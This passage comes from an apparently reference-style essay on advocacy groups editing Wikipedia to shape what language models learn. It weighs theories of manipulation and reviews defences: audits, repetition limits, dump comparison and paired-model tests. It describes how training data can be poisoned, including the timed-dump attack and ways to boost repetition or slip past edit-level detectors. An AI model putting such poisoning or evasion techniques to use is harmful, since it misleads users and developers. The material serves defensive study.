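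On Noggle's account, a volunteer who sincerely believes that hen welfare deserves three sentences in every supermarket's article isn't manipulating anyone by adding them, even if she is mistaken. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, because otherwise a fanatic could never manipulate people on the subject of their fanaticism. The disagreement matters here because nobody doubts that most animal advocates are sincere, but by an objective standard they could still be manipulating readers if their emphasis were wrong.

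The third family treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of a threat, such as nagging, guilt-tripping or wearing someone down. It fits the rulings on canvassing well. Fifty newcomers who repeat the same point don't improve the argument, but they make it tiring to resist. A single sourced sentence about eggs doesn't put that kind of pressure on anyone.

Some philosophers think all three families miss something. Moti Gorin, in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), argued that a person can manipulate someone while offering only good reasons. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) argues that the manipulator's fault is carelessness. A manipulator picks whatever method will work and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see the reasons that exist. An honest persuader wants both to succeed and to help the other person see those reasons. Klenk's view is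 a problem for any campaign that measures success by a change in a model's output, since that change doesn't show whether the campaigners cared about anything beyond producing it.

### Who the campaign influences

These theories assume a person is being influenced, and a Wikipedia edit can influence several. The first is the editor who reviews it. She sees the sentence and its source and can delete both, so the edit does not bypass her reason. But she could still be tricked if she assumes the edit is one person's isolated contribution, because she might have checked it differently if she had known about 124 others.

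Readers of the article are in nearly as good a position, except that they don't know what the editors left out. They can follow the footnote and look at the page's history.

Training does bypass a model's reason, because the software adjusts the weights to fit the egg passage without giving the model a chance to examine the source first. But it does the same with tax manuals, novels and every other sentence on Wikipedia. If that were enough for manipulation, every writer whose text is used in training would be manipulating the model. The bypassing theory therefore can't distinguish campaigners from other writers at the training stage, whatever one believes about models' minds.

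Whether the campaign persuades or manipulates the person using the model depends on what the model has learned. If the user asks about eggs and the answer includes a pledge, a date and a shortfall, the campaign has influenced the user through facts they can think about and look up. If the model has instead learned to describe the company less warmly, or to mention hens when nobody asked, the user absorbs an emphasis without being given a reason for it. That is much closer to bypassing the user's reasoning. Brazilek and colleagues hope for some of both, since they write about associations and salience as well as facts.

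A small campaign is more likely to teach a model obscure facts than to change its sympathies, and teaching it facts is easier to defend. But that does little to excuse anyone who was trying to change its sympathies.

The campaign also affects AI developers who train models on Wikipedia. A group hasn't deceived them if its edits passed Wikipedia's review honestly, but it might have if it relied on nobody noticing a pattern in its edits.

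### Five tests

Each theory suggests a test. The tests below are original to this reference, and a campaign can do well on one and badly on another.

Under the truth test, each statement should be accurate and supported by its cited source. This test follows directly from the trickery theory. Rule-following campaigns pass it by definition, so it is mostly useful for separating them from disinformation.

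A group's edits, taken together, should not give a false impression of what matters, even if each one respects due weight in its own article. A group that adds companies' missed deadlines for egg pledges to a hundred articles should also add the deadlines that companies met, if the press reported them.

Other editors should be able to find out that the group exists, what it wants and which pages it has edited. Otherwise they will mistake coordinated edits for independent ones. Under the sockpuppetry policy, closely connected users should already disclose their connection if they edit the same article or support each other in a dispute. But that advice would never apply to a group that makes only one edit per page.

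Disclosure can expose volunteers to harassment, as Gerbic said. A group could publish its list of articles without naming its members, although a determined opponent could still find their accounts in the page histories. Exposing an account name is less dangerous than exposing a real name, and members can choose whether to edit under their real names. In a bitter dispute, even publishing the list may be too much to ask. A Discord channel that strangers can join is a poor substitute for disclosure. Tech for Palestine's channel was open to the public until September 2024, but an editor looking at a celebrity's biography had no reason to know about it.

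The group should respect Wikipedia's process, which means arguing from sources and accepting defeat when it loses, rather than trying to win by numbers, persistence or intimidation, the methods the pressure theory describes.

The campaigners should be willing to explain and defend their work to everyone it affects, including the chatbot's user and the supermarket. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply a similar rule to governments in *Nudge* (2008). The rule, which they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls, bars a government from any policy it couldn't or wouldn't defend in public to its own citizens.

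A campaign fails the last test if it works only as long as people don't know about it. The supermarket doesn't have to agree to the campaign, since companies seldom welcome a record of their broken promises, and a campaign can pass even if opponents would try to undo it once they heard about it. A good way to apply the test is to imagine a chatbot adding "Animal advocates wrote this part of the Wikipedia article" to its answer. A user who had just read about a missed deadline might check the source and keep the belief, but one who had picked up only a tone would have nothing to check and might well feel used.

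### Four kinds of editing

In the first case, a poultry scientist finds that Wikipedia's article on egg production barely covers housing systems, and she fills the gap from an account that states her profession. In the second, an animal advocacy group adds passages about hens to a hundred articles on supermarkets and lists its edits on a WikiProject page. In the third, the same group chooses which articles to edit based on their likely effect on language models.

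The fourth case is a real one, involving the public relations agency Wiki-PR. Its employees used an elaborate set of concealed accounts to create, edit and maintain articles, according to The Signpost's *Articles tagged*. In October 2013, during an investigation into suspected paid editing, volunteers shut down or banned more than 250 accounts. Sue Gardner, who then ran the Wikimedia Foundation, called paid editing for promotional purposes a "black hat" practice. *Wikimedia foundation cracks down on sockpuppets paid editing wikipedia* (2013) quotes her contrasting it with a university professor editing in their own field. Wiki-PR later defended itself and condemned Wikipedia's response.

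| Test | Expert filling a gap | Open group, one kind of fact | Same group, pages chosen for models | Wiki-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Passes | Passes | Passes | Unclear |
| Proportion | Passes | Each article may pass when the set doesn't | Same, with more risk | Doubtful |
| Disclosure | Passes | Passes | Passes only if it states this aim on Wikipedia | Fails |
| Respect for the process | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
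| Open defence | Passes | Probably passes | Depends on the effect it wants | Fails |

If the expert cited mainly her own papers, she would begin to look like the skeptics who promoted a magazine their founder wrote for. Her expertise means she knows the literature, but it might also lead her to overrate her own area.

The open group's weak point is proportion, since its hundred articles may cover hens and neglect warehouse pay. That would be a fault in the text, but calling it manipulation would be too strong while the group is open about its edits and lets others correct them. Klenk's view suggests the term would start to fit if somebody showed the members a count of newspaper stories showing this imbalance and they carried on because they had never aimed for balance. They would then be indifferent to whether readers end up with a true picture.

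Wiki-PR's editing counts as manipulation even if everything it wrote was accurate. A reviewer who met several of its accounts could mistake them for independent people. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy forbids using multiple accounts to create an illusion of greater support. Such accounts deceive reviewers about the process rather than about the client. The business would also have struggled to survive if it had labeled each edit honestly.

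Paid editing can stay concealed for a long time. In 2015 Wikipedia blocked another set of accounts linked to paid edits. AFP's *Wikipedia blocks accounts linked to paid edits* (2015) reports that the investigation covered accounts in use from late April to early August, but the edits suggested that the scheme had been running "for some time" before that. So an edit that has survived review may still come from an editor who was dishonest with the reviewers.

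The Pro-Animal Wikipedians fall between the second and third cases. Their aims are public because a member co-wrote a paper about them, but a volunteer who looks after a supermarket's article is unlikely to have read it. A Wikipedia page with a list of edits and a sentence about language models would mostly solve this problem, and it is close to what the committee advised the skeptics to do.

### Whether aiming at models changes the verdict

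Wikipedia has faced a similar question about search engines. In 2011 the Arbitration Committee voted on a principle against using features of the site, such as links and templates, to manipulate search results. The committee's *Manipulation of BLPs/Proposed decision* calls this "an extremely serious abuse", particularly if the purpose is to disparage a living person. Ten of the 14 active arbitrators supported the principle and two opposed it.

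One supporter asked the committee to condemn the *attempt* to manipulate results, because the evidence he had seen suggested that links within Wikipedia barely affected Google's rankings. The committee accepted the change, so an edit made for the wrong purpose could be an abuse even if it didn't work. By that reasoning, the campaigners can't excuse themselves by pointing out that 125 edits probably have little effect on a large model.

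The two opponents also had a good argument. Xeno said that most editors, including perfectly neutral ones, want people to read their articles, and he found it hard to separate enthusiasm from artificial promotion. Roger Davies was uncomfortable with any principle that required the committee to determine motives. Both would have accepted a version that covered only the disparagement of living people.

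Someone could extend these objections to argue that aiming at models makes no difference. An editor who picks articles with many readers is following ordinary advice, and a chatbot's users are readers of a kind. The sentence about eggs reads the same, and has the same effect on a model, whatever its author intended. Other editors can judge the sentence but can only guess at the motive, so a rule against the motive would mainly catch people who admitted to it.

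A search engine dispute from the same period supports this answer up to a point. In 2012 an offensive page by the writer Dan Savage ranked near the top of searches for the American politician Rick Santorum. Fortune's *Santorum's Google problem isn't Google's problem* (2012) argued that Savage and the people who linked to the page had not tricked the ranking software. The page was popular and was about Santorum. Likewise, a sourced passage on Wikipedia does not trick a model. Gillespie (2017) also warns scholars against imagining that an algorithm works on a simple, untouched world that is merely vulnerable to manipulation. Publicists, charities and governments were writing for an audience long before anyone trained a model on their writing.

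But Santorum could still complain that the page was unfair to him, because people can wrong someone without fooling the software.

Writing for models may deserve a different verdict from writing for readers because it gives editors a reason to work where review is weakest. Obscure articles suit their aim, since less other text competes with the passage in training. An editor who writes for readers has a reason to choose articles that many people visit, where many people will also check the work.

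Campaigners might also be tempted to place a sentence where it will be repeated in training data. If they knew that K2-V2's developers had repeated the summaries of much-linked articles, they could squeeze their sentence about eggs into the summary of the supermarket's article and then link to that article from other pages. Each link might look harmless, but together they would be very close to what the committee condemned in 2011, except that the target would be a training set instead of a search engine. There is no sign that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians have done anything like this.

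The chatbot's user also has no part in Wikipedia's process, and may not know there was an egg passage to dispute. People who deliberately use Wikipedia to influence such users take on some responsibility towards them that an ordinary contributor doesn't have.

On balance, wanting to influence what chatbots say doesn't by itself make an edit wrong. A volunteer who adds a missing fact, gives it fair space and hopes that a chatbot will repeat it wrongs nobody. In one respect, this aim even encourages good editing, since the passages that ranked highest in the experiments by Brazilek and colleagues were specific and included dates, and readers would want such passages too.

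The group's aim of affecting AI models changes what it owes other editors. They can allow for a wish to inform readers without being told, because nearly everyone on the site shares it, but they can't allow for a plan to affect models unless someone tells them. If they knew about the plan, they would have a reason to look at the whole set of edits, the choice of pages and the links between them.

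The campaigners can also ask themselves whether they would have put the same sentence in the same place if no developer trained models on Wikipedia. The answer is probably yes for a supermarket whose missed deadline made the national news, but they might find the question harder for a page they picked because almost nobody reads it.

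## How sources can be weighted and audited

An AI developer can check Wikipedia text before training, decide how often to repeat it, and test the finished model's answers. Checking the text works well against vandalism but poorly against a rule-following campaign, because the campaign's edits have the qualities that the checks select for. Testing the answers is more useful, partly because it doesn't require knowing who wrote each sentence or why.

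### Comparing snapshots

Wikipedia's dumps used to be vulnerable because their timing was predictable. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that the software behind the English edition's dumps started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could therefore predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. An attacker could insert a false sentence just before then, and the dump would keep it even if a volunteer soon removed it from the site. The researchers cautiously estimated that this could have worked on 6.5 percent of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2 percent.

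They proposed that Wikipedia either copy its articles in random order, so that nobody could time an edit to land just before an article was copied, or delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. In their data, volunteers made about half of their reverts within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so waiting a day would leave a fifth as much vandalism as waiting five minutes.

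A developer can get a similar result by taking two dumps three months apart and training only on sentences that appear in both. This takes few resources, and a dataset publisher could do it once for everybody. Using an old dump doesn't have the same effect. The copy of Wikipedia used to train Olmo 3 dates from March 2023 and still contains any vandalism that was on a page when the software copied it.

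Graf and colleagues suggest related checks for the wider web. A developer could compare crawls of the same page and flag new text from visitors. It could also use provenance, the record of where text came from, to give less weight to pages where anyone can comment without logging in. Both checks suit blogs, but volunteers write all of Wikipedia's text and people can edit most articles without an account, so applying the checks literally would flag nearly the whole encyclopedia.

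The defences against badly timed vandalism depend on somebody recognising a bad edit. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult if an attacker makes gradual changes that "appear valid to human review". A rule-following campaign's edits are valid by Wikipedia's standards, so the supermarket's egg passage will probably be in both dumps. Waiting may even increase the campaign's share a little. If 100 new sentences include ten of vandalism and one about eggs, removing the vandalism during the wait raises the egg sentence's share from one in 100 to one in 90.

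### Signals in the edit history

A dump of current articles contains only their latest text, but Wikipedia's public page histories also show how old each sentence is and how many people have edited the article since it was added. A developer could give more weight to older text, but a passage can last for years because nobody else edits the page. If 25 other people have edited the supermarket's article since the egg passage was added, each of them had a chance to object.

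Counting later editors is therefore better than counting days. But it would favour busy articles over obscure ones, and the obscure ones include many biographies of women that no other encyclopedia has. A group could also raise the count by having its own members make minor edits.

Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, supplies many credibility signals with each article, including the latest editor's number of edits and date of first edit, any restrictions on who may edit the page, and how many people watch it. The company advises that trust in an edit grows only over several revisions, however trusted the first editor is. Its *What are Credibility Signals* states that the signals are not meant to sort good edits from bad ones, and customers have to decide what to do with them.

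One of the signals is revert risk, the estimated probability that other editors will undo an edit. In Wikimedia Enterprise's own example, an editor with 1,632 edits tried to simplify one cell of the fact box in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, and the estimated risk was 72 percent. The score predicts other editors' behaviour, so a slanted passage that none of them objects to should get a low score.

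Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, describe a model that estimates how likely an edit is to be reverted, covering 47 languages. They trained it on six months of edits and tested it on the following week, when editors reverted about 7 percent of all edits. At a setting that caught three-quarters of the reverted edits, 28 percent of the edits it flagged had been reverted, compared with 22 percent for ORES, the older system. These flags can help a volunteer decide what to check first, but a developer who deleted everything the model flagged would mostly delete text that editors had kept.

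The model relied most on whether the editor was logged in. A crude rule that flagged every anonymous edit did fairly well by itself. A campaign volunteer with a registered account and a few hundred accepted edits would look safe by this measure, while an anonymous reader who corrected a supermarket's founding date might not.

Scores for references are even kinder to campaigns. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, defined two of them. Reference need is the proportion of sentences requiring a citation that don't have one:

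$$\text{reference need}=1-\frac{\text{sentences with a citation}}{\text{sentences that need one}}$$

Reference risk is the proportion of an article's references that come from sources Wikipedia's editors have deprecated or blacklisted. It stayed below 1 percent throughout the decade studied. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsed references with scoring models* announces a version of this score for its customers.

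Suppose 20 sentences in the supermarket's article need a citation and 12 have one. The article's reference need, the share of those sentences still missing a citation, is 40 percent. A volunteer then adds two sentences about eggs, each with a newspaper citation, so 14 of 22 sentences have one and the reference need falls to about 36 percent. If the group did this to a hundred articles, a developer who favoured well-referenced pages would give all hundred slightly more weight.

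Software can also look for biased wording. Johnson and colleagues list a dataset of edits that broke Wikipedia's content policies, which researchers can use to train a detector of neutrality violations. Such a detector might catch "the chain treats its hens cruelly", but it couldn't detect whether two neutrally worded sentences about hens gave the subject undue weight.

### Why detecting campaigns edit by edit fails

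Even a much better detector would have trouble, because campaign edits are rare. Suppose one edit in 1,000 belongs to a campaign. A detector has 90 percent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90 percent of campaign edits, and 95 percent specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 95 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 edits:

| | Campaign edits | Other edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
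| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8 percent, are correct. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.91 percent for half of its alarms to be correct.

These assumptions are generous. Trokhymovych and colleagues' figures imply that their model also flags about 15 percent of the edits that nobody reverts. A campaign detector of similar quality would be right in roughly one alarm out of 200. Training it would also require a large, reliable collection of known campaign edits, whereas vandalism detectors can learn from millions of reverts. The assumed rate of one campaign edit in 1,000 is probably far too high for a group as small as the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. Trokhymovych and colleagues put the pace of editing across Wikipedia at about 16 pages per second, so the group's 125 edits match about eight seconds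 of ordinary activity.

Looking at accounts instead of single edits helps. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a campaign and the detector flags three of its edits out of three. Each alarm is 18 times as likely for a campaign edit as for an ordinary one, since $0.90/0.05=18$. If the alarms are independent, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{999}\times 18^3\approx 5.8$$

which is a probability of about 85 percent. But they usually won't be independent. A poultry scientist who improves three articles about eggs would set off the detector three times for the same innocent reason. The method also does badly against a group whose members make only one or two edits each.

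A developer interested in slant would do better to monitor a topic. It could count the sentences about hens in every supermarket's article each month, look for sudden changes, and ask a person to read the new passages. A slow campaign might not produce a sudden change, but it would still raise the total. Formisano and colleagues similarly combined automated and manual methods to study American politicians' pages. They used revert-risk scores and a statistical test for dates when editing patterns changed, then classified more than 1,700 edits by hand.

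Page histories are public, so a university student could audit one topic in a few weeks. The student would describe the topic's coverage without accusing anyone of running a campaign.

### Limits on repetition

Developers can limit how many times a model trains on any one source without judging its content. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any category of Olmo 3's pretraining text more than about four to seven times. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter limit of 2.5 for a model covering 34 European languages, set partly because models become more likely to memorise text after three or four repetitions. Wikimedia Enterprise, which has a commercial interest in heavy use of Wikipedia, instead recommends repeating it several times.

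A limit works only if the developer counts copies across sources. Bergmanis and colleagues tested whether their model could complete documents from its training data, and it came fairly close to reproducing a long set of medical instructions in Estonian. The text had appeared three times in the Estonian data and twice in a collection of translations, as well as in other languages. The egg passage could similarly enter the training data three times, from a Wikipedia dump, from a web crawl and as a generated question and answer, while each source stayed within its own limit.

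Limits that count copies keep a model from depending too heavily on one site, but they leave any tilt inside the site unchanged.

### Filtering by topic: TildeOpen

Developers can also remove whole subjects. TildeOpen's treatment of Russian-language text is a rare documented case. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, was worried about Russian state propaganda on the open web, including the Pravda network's sites. Bergmanis and colleagues first blocked web domains that were on lists of disinformation sources or under EU sanctions. They describe complying with the sanctions as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

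The remaining text still included a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. They made the clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. They kept text on the same subjects in the other languages.

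They justify the difference by pointing to Russian law. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and a December 2022 law restricts what anyone may publish about LGBT people. Russian web pages on these subjects therefore tend to present one side because the state has silenced the other. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on whether Tilde's staff like the opinions they removed.

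The filter removes much more than the argument for it justifies, though. Exiled journalists and Ukrainians also write in Russian, and the state hasn't suppressed every Russian page on history. A filter that selects by topic would delete a Russian-language advice page for gay teenagers along with the propaganda against them. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

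They also didn't measure whether the filter worked. Training was too expensive for them to compare versions of the model with and without particular choices, and they didn't evaluate political bias because, they explain, suitable tests don't exist for most of their languages. So the model may give better answers about the war than it otherwise would, or it may know less about it in Russian.

The argument from censorship doesn't apply to animal welfare, since no law stops egg producers from publishing their side or editors from citing it. The method wouldn't fit either, because it sorts whole documents. A supermarket's article with two sentences about eggs would almost certainly be placed in a cluster about shops, so a filter for animal welfare would keep the campaign's passage and delete the encyclopedia's article on battery cages.

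### Training paired models

A tilt in the text may not change what a model answers. The most direct way to find out is to train models that differ only in the campaign's edits. Wikipedia suits this kind of test unusually well, because its page histories preserve each article as it stood before and after every edit. A tester could prepare four versions of the same training data:

| Version | The articles that the campaign edited | What a comparison with "before" measures |
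|---|---|---|
| Before | As they stood just before the edit | |
| After | As they stood just after it | The effect of the campaign |
| Same topic | With passages on animal welfare by other writers, of equal length | The effect of the subject |
| Other topic | With passages on warehouse pay or similar, of equal length | The effect of adding any text on conduct |

If the "after" and "same topic" models give similar answers, the effect came from the subject rather than from how the campaign wrote about it. Brazilek and colleagues suggest this kind of control for future work.

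The tester would also have to search the rest of the data for copies of the egg passage. A copy on a mirror site would leave the passage in the "before" version and make the campaign look weaker than it was. News stories about the pledge should stay in all four versions, because they would exist without the campaign.

All the models should then go through identical post-training, since the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded at that stage. After that, the tester should score answers instead of perplexity, because the two measures can favour different text. In experiments by Brazilek and colleagues, passages with concrete commitments and dates did most to improve a model's predictions. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports behavioural tests of models trained on small sets of text about animal welfare, in which moral and evaluative wording shifted the models' reasoning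 more than concrete description did. If the same is true of encyclopedia articles, Wikipedia's neutrality policy already limits how far a campaign can change a model's sympathies, because it keeps most such wording out.

Any difference is likely to be small. Suppose 10 percent of the "before" model's answers about companies' conduct mention hens, and the campaign raises this to 12 percent. A tester would need about 3,800 answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. Models trained on the same text in a different order also vary by chance, so each version needs several training runs.

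A university group could afford to do this with small models. Graf and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights in about nine hours on four machines. If each machine had eight processors, a run would cost about $600 at the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Five runs of each version would cost about $12,000 before post-training. However, a model this size stores much less knowledge than a commercial one and may retain less of the training data about a single supermarket.

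A larger test could start from a partly trained model. The Allen Institute for AI has released intermediate versions of Olmo 3, so outsiders could continue training a separate copy of one with each of the four sets of articles. Ettinger and colleagues at the institute use a similar procedure to choose data. They train a model on a mixture of 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compare it with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They look for gains in abilities such as mathematics and coding, but the same procedure could test for slant.

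Two runs of 100 billion tokens with their 32-billion-weight model took about a day and a half on two groups of 512 processors. That works out at roughly $37,000 per run, or $3,700 for a run of 10 billion tokens. Five short runs of each version would cost about $74,000, plus post-training. A well-funded research institute or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could afford this.

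A short run of this kind would exaggerate the campaign's influence. If the model trained nine times on each of the 118 passages, at 200 tokens per passage, they would make up about 0.002 percent of the run. That is about 1,500 times their share of the training data for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and there would be much less later training to weaken their effect. If the test clearly showed no change, that would therefore be reassuring about larger models. A positive result would be harder to interpret, and might justify a test that includes the articles from the start of pretraining.

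Only a developer is likely to pay to train extra versions of a model. Ettinger and colleagues put the full cost of their 32-billion-weight model at about $2.75 million, so each extra version would cost about the same. A leading commercial model would cost far more, which would be hard to justify for 125 edits.

### Auditing the answers

A developer can check whether a model's answers are tilted, without training anything, by asking it the same questions about many comparable companies and counting how often each subject comes up. The paired welfare and general queries that Brazilek and colleagues wrote are a good starting point. An audit would also need broader questions, such as whether a supermarket is a responsible company, because those don't specify which subjects the answer should cover.

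The auditor then compares the answers with independent sources. If $A$ is the percentage of answers that mention a subject and $N$ is the percentage of newspaper stories on the companies' conduct that cover it, one simple measure is

$$\text{tilt}=\frac{A_{\text{hens}}/A_{\text{pay}}}{N_{\text{hens}}/N_{\text{pay}}}$$

Suppose 30 percent of the answers mention hens and 10 percent mention warehouse pay, while newspapers cover the two equally often. The tilt is then 3. If newspapers had covered hens three times as often, the tilt would be 1, because the answers would match the balance of newspaper coverage.

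The choice of publications matters, because trade magazines for egg producers will have a different ratio from national dailies. An auditor should calculate the tilt against several collections of sources and publish all the results. If the tilt is well above 1 against every collection, it hardly matters which one is right. Newspapers have their own biases, but they are the main standard that Wikipedia's due weight rule would apply to an article about a supermarket.

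To look for the cause of a tilt, the auditor can include similar companies whose articles the campaign never edited. If the model mentions hens equally often for both groups, the emphasis probably comes from other text or from post-training. If it mentions them mainly for the edited companies, the campaign is a plausible explanation, though the volunteers may have chosen those companies because they had broken well-publicised promises. Comparing an older model with a newer one helps to separate these possibilities. If mentions of hens rise from 12 to 20 percent for the edited companies and from 11 to 15 percent for the others, the auditor still has to explain why the rise was four percentage points larger for the edited companies.

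The auditor should ask each question twice, once with web search on and once with it off. A tilt that appears only with search on may come from the current Wikipedia article, which editors could fix the same day. A tilt that appears with search off comes from training, and only the developer can do much about it.

An audit that asked ten questions about each of 200 companies, ten times per question, would produce 20,000 answers, which would probably cost hundreds of dollars to collect. Most of the audit's expense would be the weeks of work needed to count newspaper stories and check how software had classified the answers. A university, newspaper, charity or supermarket could manage it, which is a big advantage over tests that need a developer's cooperation.

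It also means that people with a cause will run audits. An animal charity could choose questions that make a model look indifferent to hens, and a supermarket could choose ones that make it look obsessed with them. Auditors can reduce this problem by publishing most of their questions and their counting method before they collect answers. They should keep a few questions secret until afterwards, because a developer that knew all of them could train its model to do well on the test. For example, a model could get a perfect score by adding a sentence about pay every time it mentioned hens, but this would annoy users.

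### What developers should do first

Developers could reasonably adopt these tools in the following order, starting with measures that need few resources and treat all causes alike, before those that need more resources or single out particular causes.

1. Audit answers regularly and publish the results. An audit measures what users actually receive, and it can catch a slant from publicists or state media as easily as one from Wikipedia's volunteers. No developer appears to have published one that compares causes with their coverage in independent sources.

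2. Record which version of each article went into training, and leave out text that editors soon removed. This deals with vandalism and makes later tests possible. Ettinger and colleagues have released their training data and give the date of their Wikipedia copy, which few developers do, but they don't describe checking it against later reverts.

3. Limit repetition, counting copies from every source. The teams behind Olmo 3 and TildeOpen both set limits. Neither limit would catch every paraphrase or translation of the same passage.

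4. Train paired models when an audit finds a large tilt that nobody can explain. The short comparison runs for Olmo 3 come closest to this, although their purpose was to improve the model's abilities. No developer seems to have published a comparison of Wikipedia articles before and after a campaign.

5. Use edit histories to decide which topics a person should read, and don't discount individual passages automatically. Wikimedia Enterprise offers the necessary data to AI companies, but its customers rarely explain what they do with it.

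6. Filter out a topic only if there is strong evidence that one side can't publish, and test the model with and without the filter. Bergmanis and colleagues believe they were the first to filter training data for state propaganda in this way. They explained their reasons and the filter's limits openly, so other people can argue with the decision.
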